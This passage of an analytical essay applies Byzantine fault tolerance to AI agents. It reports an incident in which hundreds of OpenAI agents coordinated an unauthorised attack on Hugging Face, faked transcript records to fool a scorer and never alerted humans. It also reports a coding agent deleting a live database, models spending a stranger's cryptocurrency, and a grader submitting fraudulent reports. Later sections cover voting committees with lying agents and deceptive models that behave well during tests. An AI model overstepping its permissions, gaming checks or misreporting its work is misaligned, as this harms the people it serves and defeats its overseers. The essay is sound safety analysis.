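The agents divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for useful data, and a few mainly coordinated the rest. One coordinator wrote roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

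The agents also had the usual problems of distributed systems. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came, although the others might not have seen the message yet. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures, which Lamport and colleagues had proposed to help loyal generals agree despite traitors, helped these agents coordinate work that OpenAI had never authorised.

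Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical". The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

Some of the behaviour comes close to a Byzantine fault in the strict sense. The agents openly told one another how they were cheating while looking for ways to show the scoring program a record of honest work. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, though the entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

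The investigation also had a common-mode problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues relied on it because the transcripts were so long. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

### More faulty parts than the limit

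These agents had different tasks and were not replicas, and OpenAI relied on isolation rather than voting. If a company did use 1,200 such agents as the members of a Byzantine protocol, it could tolerate at most 399 faulty ones, because the protocol needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faults. With about 700 agents taking part in an attack, the guarantee would not hold. Even a simple majority vote could tolerate only 599.

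The Byzantine model allows faulty parts to communicate and follow a common plan, but it does not allow them to recruit healthy ones. It assumes that a loyal general who receives a traitor's message still carries out the algorithm, whereas an agent that reads a message may change what it is trying to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to act against Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

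As an example with invented numbers, suppose each copy on its own misbehaves in 1% of tasks. The table gives the share of tasks in which more copies misbehave than a Byzantine protocol can tolerate.

| How misbehaviour arises | 4 copies (limit: 1) | 100 copies (limit: 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each copy | 0.06% | Practically 0 |
| In all copies at once, from a shared trigger | 1% | 1% |
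| Independently at first, then each other copy joins with a probability of 90% | 3.9% | 63% |

Extra copies make the system safer if faults are independent, and make no difference if all copies respond to the same trigger. If misbehaviour spreads from one copy to another, extra copies make the system less safe, because any one of them can start it.

The real incident involved both a shared fault and spreading between agents. OpenAI traces the research model's behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating and had taught it to collaborate. Every copy had these tendencies in its weights, but they mostly stayed dormant. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main board.

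Impossible tasks seem to have been an important trigger. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. Developers can remove such triggers before they know how to fix the underlying fault.

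### Parts that break the rules when it pays

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, dealt with another case in which a limit on the number of faulty parts is unrealistic. One of their examples is a dormitory where 500 students store backups on one another's computers. Any student could save disk space by altering the software, so all of them have a reason to break the rules. Their model divides the computers, or nodes, into three kinds:

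- **Byzantine** nodes may do anything for any reason. They may be broken, or they may be pursuing some benefit that the designer does not know about.
- **Altruistic** nodes follow the protocol even when breaking it would pay.
- **Rational** nodes break the protocol if, and only if, this increases their net benefit. The designer knows how they measure benefit.

The protocol has to work with up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine nodes, even if all the others are rational. With 500 students, up to 166 of their computers can be Byzantine. The designer has to ensure that the other 334 can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that harm the service.

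If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data in a signed message, the two messages together prove that it is at fault. Silence is harder to prove, because a third party cannot tell whether the accused computer failed to reply or the accuser is lying. The protocol therefore lets each computer refuse service to another that has not sent an expected message.

"Rational" describes part of what OpenAI's agents did. They cheated mostly on tasks they could not solve honestly, and they aimed for a high score. But in Aiyer and colleagues' model the designer must know what a rational node is trying to gain, and OpenAI did not anticipate that its agents would try to satisfy a check that did not exist. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Altruism in the model means following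 the protocol, so this behavior does not count as altruistic.

The model also assumes that rational nodes do not collude, and it counts any that do as Byzantine. The 700 attackers were therefore Byzantine, even if each had an understandable reason for joining. The rational category helps explain why agents cheated, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### If misconduct responds to incentives

If a part breaks the rules because it pays, a designer can change what pays instead of adding more parts. Suppose that successful cheating earns a reward R, the chance of detection is d, detected cheating costs a penalty P, and honest work earns H on average. Cheating pays if

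(1 − d) × R − d × P > H

On an impossible task, H is zero. If there is also no penalty, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever it might go undetected. With R = 1 and d = 0.5, either a penalty of 1 or a reward of 0.5 for reporting that the task is impossible would remove this advantage.

OpenAI is now training models with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. There is some evidence that giving models an honest way out helps, since GPT-5 cheated much less in ImpossibleBench when it could hand the problem to a human. Copies of a model share the same weights, so their failures aren't independent and voting among them doesn't work, but a successful correction to the weights is more effective because it reaches every copy.

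Penalties are harder to apply to agents than to students' computers. Aiyer and colleagues assume that members have lasting identities and want to stay in the service. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so the threat of later exclusion doesn't deter it. The agents that recruited volunteers for risky experiments often looked for those with little of their budget left, who had less to lose.

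The rewards also shape the model during training. After training, the model responds to what it infers about the current scoring program, and the agents in this incident inferred wrongly. Correct incentives in training would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can do great harm without pursuing a high score or any other evident goal. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

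The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that its login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live data, and the crisis for the company and its customers lasted 30 hours.

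The backups were on the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. This was a common-mode fault in the storage, separate from any fault in the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the agent had access to more than the test copy.

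The agent was trying to fix a credential problem, and deleting the database did not help. No group of agents was working towards the deletion. A confirmation step or a separate backup would probably have prevented most of the harm, but they offer less protection against hundreds of agents that share discoveries and keep looking for a way around them.

### Further incidents

In October 2026, OpenAI added four incidents to a public list, bringing the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four happened in June and that OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one of those two, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and an automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another incident, a model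 paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency.

On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. A grader can itself be faulty, so adding one does not guarantee an honest check.

The list cannot show how common such incidents are, because it contains only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

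### Alignment, security or both

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure the Hugging Face break-in was. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who argued that the models had followed the goal they were given, though in an unexpected way. It also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sees a growing tendency for models to cheat and scheme to achieve a goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways.

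Others put more weight on security. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the break-in more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and objects to describing the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing. Live Science emphasises that OpenAI's security measures failed to keep the models inside the experiment. The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that the testing was normal practice and that the models' capability was what had changed.

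Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke the day after OpenAI's first announcement, and later evidence makes his description look incomplete. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. The transcripts show agents recognising that the user had not authorised an attack on Hugging Face, and some drifting from their own tasks to work for the group.

Good evidence also supports the security explanation. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and OpenAI had left out protections it uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software from those products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, but it doesn't show that the tendency was absent from the weights.

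A failure can result from more than one fault. The break-in happened because the agents cheated instead of reporting that their tasks were impossible, and because the insecure test environment let them reach Hugging Face. OpenAI could have prevented it by fixing either fault.

Outside a test, agents often can't be isolated. People give them internet access and credentials because the work requires it, as PocketOS did, and safety then depends more on how the agents use that access.

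## Measuring whether errors repeat or scatter

OpenAI's agents spent days working towards a high score, whereas the agent at PocketOS made one destructive mistake in an otherwise routine task. To find out which kind of failure is more typical, researchers can give a model the same task many times with random sampling on. An error that comes back every time has a stable cause, such as something the model learned in training, while one that appears in only some attempts depends partly on chance.

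In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured whether errors repeat or scatter in several language models. They asked whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal. Their measurements are also relevant to replicas, because running one model ten times is equivalent to running ten copies with the same weights and sampling from each separately. An error that appears in every attempt is therefore a common-mode fault, one that all the replicas would share.

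### Bias and variance

Suppose y is the right answer to a question, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is its average answer over many attempts, all written as lists of numbers. Then

average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

or, in words,

error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues define

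error-incoherence = total variance / total error

If the value is 0, the model gives the same answer on every attempt, so all its errors repeat. If it is 1, the average answer is right and all the errors come from variation between attempts.

For example, on questions with two options, we can write the right option as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2. Model A always gets the same 4 out of 10 questions wrong and the other 6 right. It has no variance, so its average squared error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 is all bias.

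Model B fails every question 40% of the time, at random:

1. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4).
2. Bias² is the squared distance from there to (1, 0), which is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.
3. A right attempt is at a squared distance of 0.32 from the average, and a wrong one at 0.72. The variance is therefore 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.
4. The total error is 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.8, the same as model A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
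|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right answers, one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers, majority of 25 attempts | 60% | 85% |
| Right answers, majority of 101 attempts | 60% | 98% |

An ordinary test would give the two models the same score. Majority voting repairs B almost completely and leaves A unchanged.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model fails. If a model has probability p of failing each two-option question, bias² is 2p², variance is 2p(1 − p), and error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that fails 1% of the time therefore scores 0.99, much higher than model B, even though its answers are far more consistent than B's.

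### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with at least 30 attempts at each question.

| Benchmark | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in real software projects | Code that passes every unit test |
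| Model-Written Evals | Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals | The answer labelled as safe |

For the science questions, the researchers made the 30 attempts by using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampling three answers with each set. They also let Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models give a probability for each option, so that an uncertain model could split the probability among options instead of picking a letter at random.

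The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, coding and safety questions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions take longer and cause more mistakes, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning destabilises a model, because for some questions a short argument may support only one option, while a longer one can be made to support several.

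Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning gives the model more chances to find and correct its mistakes.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. Switching it on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

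The two findings are compatible, partly because the measures differ. Althoubi compared wrong answers only with one another. Error-incoherence also counts how often the model departs from a right answer, so it can be high even if the few wrong answers are identical. Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14%, so fewer problems were left to decide by voting.

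### Do larger models scatter more?

Hägele and colleagues sorted the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

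The paper's abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. The research team agreed that some of its writing had overstated the implications and revised its blog post. The post now describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent".

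There is also a problem with the ratio itself, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. The main results of Hägele and colleagues use a measure called KL divergence instead of squared distance. It is based on the logarithms of probabilities, and it averages them in a way that strongly favours the most common answer. If each attempt is a single letter, then approximately

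error = (1 − r) × L

bias² = (m − r) × L

variance = (1 − m) × L

where r is the share of attempts that give the right answer, m is the share that give the model's most common answer, and L is a constant. When the most common answer is right, m equals r and the bias disappears. A model that is right on eight attempts out of nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence of 1. One that gives the same wrong answer on eight attempts out of nine gets only 0.125.

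Adding up over many questions has a further effect, which an example with invented numbers shows. Two models answer 100 questions many times each.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 40 | 5 |
| Questions it gets wrong 30% of the time | 20 | 10 |
| Questions it always gets right | 40 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 92% |
| Attempts that depart from its usual answer | 6% | 3% |
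| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The large model changes its answer half as often, yet its incoherence is almost three times as high. It correctly answers most of the questions that the small model always got wrong, so it makes fewer of the repeated errors that lower incoherence. Squared distance gives lower values, 0.09 for the small model and 0.26 for the large one, but the same trend.

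Graham and colleagues re-analysed the original data with four simpler measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, as they were on the science questions.

This doesn't make the original figures wrong. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what errors look like when they occur, and a larger share of the large model's remaining errors don't repeat. But the figures are not evidence that larger models behave more erratically.

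Better evidence for that idea comes from agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. It suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The agents usually took similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which may be harmless.

### A toy optimiser

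In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. The height at position x was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines how steeply the ground rises in each direction. Positions had four coordinates, and the ground curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which made the landscape a narrow valley.

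A conventional program generated the training data by taking downhill steps of a fixed length. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to b, and variance was the scatter of the end points. Sampling was turned off, so the scatter came from the different starting points.

Bias and variance both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

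The LessWrong post objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. They got stuck because they could not follow the valley, not because they were heading somewhere else. The training data also contained only one goal, so these models, unlike the CoinRun agent, had no alternative goal to learn.

### Do repeated errors reveal a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. On this reading, bias is a sign of a wrong goal and variance is a sign of no stable goal.

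High bias is a poor sign of a wrong goal, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time when it has learned something false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine Qwen and Llama models questions about trivia and science. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 random samples all agreed with it. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models, or slightly more common. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data cause some of the self-consistent errors.

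Variance in a system's errors doesn't rule out a goal either. A footballer who wants to score varies the direction of penalty kicks, because a goalkeeper can save a predictable shot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did many different things in pursuit of one high score.

Whether such behaviour counts as variance depends on what the researchers record. The footballer looks erratic if they record the direction of each shot, but consistent if they record only whether the ball went in. In the comments under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the research team used this distinction to answer criticism that it had assumed away deceptive AI. It argued that a deceptive system would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome, so its failures would show up as bias. That is true if the test records that outcome, but a system that behaves well during tests and waits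 for a better opportunity would show little bias until then.

A commenter defended the measure more carefully, arguing that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach it, and would act at random only when that worked at least as well. Its failures should therefore be fairly consistent. Widely scattered failures would then be some evidence against a stable wrong goal, although the commenter considered this evidence extremely weak.

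Another objection is that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the danger. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is close to 1, but the post argues that this doesn't show the model won't pursue harmful goals. The team replied that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal would differ between copies and over time. Those differences would make it harder for copies to work together, but an average over test questions can't show how much harm the small consistent part of the error might do.

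Scattered errors can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post from March 2026, distinguishes an agent that loses track of important information during a long task, one that never looks for the information, and one that has the information but weighs it wrongly. It proposes repeating the information just before the decision, or giving the agent a tool for finding out more, to see which failures disappear. The post says lost information is probably the most common cause, but it reports no results.

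### A known right answer

Researchers can measure variance by comparing attempts with one another, but to measure bias they need a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues could measure only variance for safety questions with free-text answers, because no single answer was correct. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the answers scattered.

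An operator who doesn't know the correct answers is in the same position. Model A gives the same answer on every attempt, so it looks perfect to anyone who only checks for consistency. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that flags an answer as doubtful if repeated samples differ in meaning. It caught scattered errors well, but on self-consistent errors it was about as good as guessing.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries that a model's answers could stay consistent while gradually departing from reality, for example after a series of updates. An organisation that checks only for consistency would miss this. Measuring bias against up-to-date answers would catch it, but many workplaces have no list of right answers to compare with. (Kinne founded VeracIQ, which offers a method for detecting such drift.)

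Kinne also argues that the results don't justify shifting attention from wrong goals to accidents. Hägele and colleagues don't quite recommend that. They want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, because they split bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what the developers intended

As models improve, variance and departure from the training objective should both shrink, but a flaw in the objective itself remains. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about models that learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating.

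### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and all the models they tested are now out of date. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the newer Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They asked 175 questions 20 times each, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions, meaning that one speaker could not sincerely hold two of them at once.

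They chose the questions to exclude two harmless reasons for varied answers: ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings, and indifference, where the model has no preference. In an earlier experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of the earlier variation may have come from forcing an indifferent model to choose.

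With these causes largely removed, the models rarely contradicted themselves. They took an average of about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. But most of the questions were short and had clear answers, and the models didn't work as agents, so the results don't refute the finding about long and difficult tasks.

Narrowly fine-tuned models were much less consistent. The version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code took about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave one. It sometimes described itself as seeking power and sometimes as having noble intentions. Researchers use such models to study what a misaligned AI might do, but these models may be a poor guide to an AI that pursues a single goal. In another pair of fine-tuned models, mixing an equal amount of ordinary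 data into the training restored consistency.

### Which failures voting can repair

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of combining attempts by having o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaging the answers in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value and didn't change the bias. For model B in the example, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and leave bias² at 0.32. A vote would reduce model B's error further, because it picks the option closest to the average, which for model B is the right one.

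Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose model C gets each two-option question wrong 60% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.4, not far below model B's 0.6, but a majority vote over 101 attempts is right only 2% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that, as attempts are added, the vote converges exponentially fast to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

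*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that majority voting reduced the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B from 76% to 32% on a test of checking altered maths solutions. The model consistently applied a wrong rule, and voting reinforced it.

With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and the rest divide equally among three wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) includes a dataset in which the right answer had a majority on only 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%. Voting can get at most 45% of those problems right, however many attempts it combines.

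Repetition can therefore mask an error if the right answer is still the model's most common one. An engineer can estimate how often it is by testing the model repeatedly on questions with known answers. Error-incoherence alone is not enough to tell whether repetition will help, as models B and C show, but a value near 0 is a clear sign that it won't.

Many actions also can't be repeated. A user can ask a model for five diagnoses and take the most common one, but an agent that has deleted a database can't try again and keep the majority result, so the vote has to take place before the agent acts.

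When errors repeat, trying a different model may be more useful than another attempt by the same model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

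## Committees of language models that vote

Asking one model again can't correct a mistake that it makes every time, but a different model might not make that mistake. This is the main argument for committees, in which several language models answer the same question and a program acts on the answer that most of them give. Some researchers have treated these committees as a version of the Byzantine generals problem, with models in place of the generals.

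### A proposal to act only on consensus

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several models side by side in critical systems and treating any that misbehave as Byzantine. Their design works as follows:

1. Every model receives the same input, such as a camera image or a user's question.
2. Each model proposes an answer or an action.
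3. The models vote, either through a separate voting program or by exchanging messages under an algorithm such as Castro and Liskov's.
4. The system acts only if enough of them agree.
5. A supervisor restarts or replaces any model that the others often outvote.

They adopt the 3f + 1 rule for the committee's size. Free-text answers are hard to compare, so they suggest reducing each answer to one of a few commands, such as "brake" or "continue". They also want the models to differ in design, training data, hardware and vendor. They claim that no single faulty or deceptive model could then easily steer the system into an unsafe state.

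deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five models. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. They count this as a success because the fifth model is wrong in their example. If it were right, the same vote would send the car into a pedestrian. Braking for a plastic bag usually does much less harm, so a designer might prefer to brake whenever any one model votes to do so. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that acting on a single alarm misses fewer hazards but lets one faulty model stop the car.

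Castro and Liskov's algorithm also solves a narrower problem than the proposal requires. A leader proposes something, and the other replicas check with one another that they all received the same proposal, which prevents the leader from telling them different things. Healthy replicas then get the same result because they run the same program on the same request, but healthy language models may give different answers to the same question. If the leader sends the same wrong answer to everyone, the messages match, and the other models still have to judge whether the answer is right. deVadoss and Artzt want them to validate it but don't specify how.

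The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show whether real models fail independently enough for the scheme to work. deVadoss and Artzt accept that a design flaw shared by more than f models voids the guarantee, and that models with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". As an example of a precaution, they cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran identical software while a fifth ran a separately written program as a backup.

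### Six faulty agents out of seven

A scheme from November 2025 appears to do far better than the classical limit. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of seven computers can tolerate at most two faulty ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that seven agents found the right answers even though six of them were Byzantine.

The Byzantine agents in these experiments were weaker models that answered as well as they could. One set of tests used GPT-4o-mini for the honest agent and GPT-3.5-turbo for the six faulty ones. Another used Llama 3.1 for the honest agent and Llama 3 for the faulty ones. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions on which the stronger model did much better.

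Their method gives more influence to confident agents:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from the agent itself or from a small classifier that reads the agent's activations.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it is connected to, and adopts the answer of a more confident one.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

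With the classifier and every agent connected to every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% (on average, one agent of seven) to 100%, both on maths problems and on questions about whether a request was safe to answer. The same method reached 100% when 14 of the 15 agents were faulty.

Self-reported confidence worked less well. The share of right answers rose from 70% to 90% on maths but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions. The 70% also shows how mild the faults were. Even if the honest agent was right every time, the six faulty agents must have been right in

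(7 × 0.70 − 1)/6 = 65%

of cases before any discussion.

No agent falsified its reported confidence. Zheng and colleagues had trained the classifier on answers labelled as right or wrong, and it judged about 85% of answers correctly on other maths problems. In effect, the group had a fairly good grader, which can pick the right answer even if only one agent gives it. Such a grader is useful, but its success doesn't refute the theorem.

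The theorem covers everything that faulty computers might do, including lying about their confidence, and these agents did none of the worst things. It also concerns agreement among the healthy computers, and a group with only one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with it. Finally, a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, but an agent can solve a maths problem by itself, so a strong agent that ignored its neighbours would be just as accurate with six faulty neighbours as with none.

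### An agent that lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the same scheme against an agent that lies. Most of their groups had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. The adversary sent an answer to a different question and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

The confidence-weighted scheme failed with one adversary among seven agents, even though that is well within the classical limit. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 62% of the agents' answers were right before the discussion. When every agent was connected to every other, none were right afterwards. The adversary claimed complete confidence, which outweighed the lower confidence that honest agents reported, so the other agents adopted its answer.

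Lee and colleagues propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others report about themselves. Each agent grades its own answer and its neighbours' answers, then discards up to F of the lowest-graded answers, but only those it graded below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer allows for, which was three in these experiments. The agent then reads the remaining answers and either revises its own or keeps it. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

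The table shows how often the majority of all seven agents was right at the end, with every agent connected to every other.

| Test | Strong, weak and adversarial agents | Confidence-weighted scheme | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | 4, 2, 1 | 43% | 80% |
| Common-sense questions (30) | 4, 2, 1 | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 4, 2, 1 | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025, another maths competition | 4, 0, 3 | 10% | 93% |

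The group in the last row had three adversaries, one more than the classical limit. Its four honest agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had solved every problem before the discussion began. Four is a majority of seven, so a plain vote without any discussion would have scored 100%. The new method only limited the damage that the discussion did. Weaker agents gained more, with small Qwen models improving from 42% to 55% in a separate test on 500 maths problems.

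This result doesn't refute the theorem either. A Byzantine guarantee has to hold against every possible attack, and Lee and colleagues tried only one. An answer to a different question is also easier to recognise than a plausible mistake. They prove that, if the network has enough connections, the answers an agent keeps will have grades at least as high as the lowest grade it gives to any reliable agent. But the agent's own model assigns those grades and, as they point out, an overconfident agent may give right answers low grades, discard them and stay wrong.

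### Agents that fail to agree

Agents can also fail where a simple program would succeed. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50. The group had to agree on any one of these numbers within 50 rounds. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice to the others and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop.

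In 600 runs without any faulty agents, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. A conventional program could solve this version in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. Although every agent was honest, the larger model succeeded in only 59.1% of runs when its instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, compared with 75.4% when they didn't.

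Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. The faulty agents were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number and invent reasons for it, but they had to send the same message to everyone, so they were not Byzantine in the strict sense. The game had no confidence scores for them to falsify. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

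Some of these failures occurred within the classical limit, under which 11 computers can agree despite three faulty ones. The game also required the agreed value to come from a healthy agent, which the classical algorithms don't guarantee. Again, the failures don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees agreement if the healthy computers carry out a suitable algorithm exactly. These agents had only a goal and a chance to talk. An engineer who needs several models to agree can let the models produce the answers and leave the exchange of votes to ordinary software.

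### Wrong answers as crashes

A committee needs fewer members if its designer assumes milder faults. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that divides a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and the largest group wins. If the vote is too divided, the system adds agents, up to a total of 13. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues claim to meet it with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time.

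They classify wrong answers as crash faults because the models aren't adversarial, and conclude that 2f + 1 agents are enough. But a wrong answer is a wrong-value failure even if it is unintentional. If agents could fail only by crashing, every answer received would be correct, and there would be no need to compare answers.

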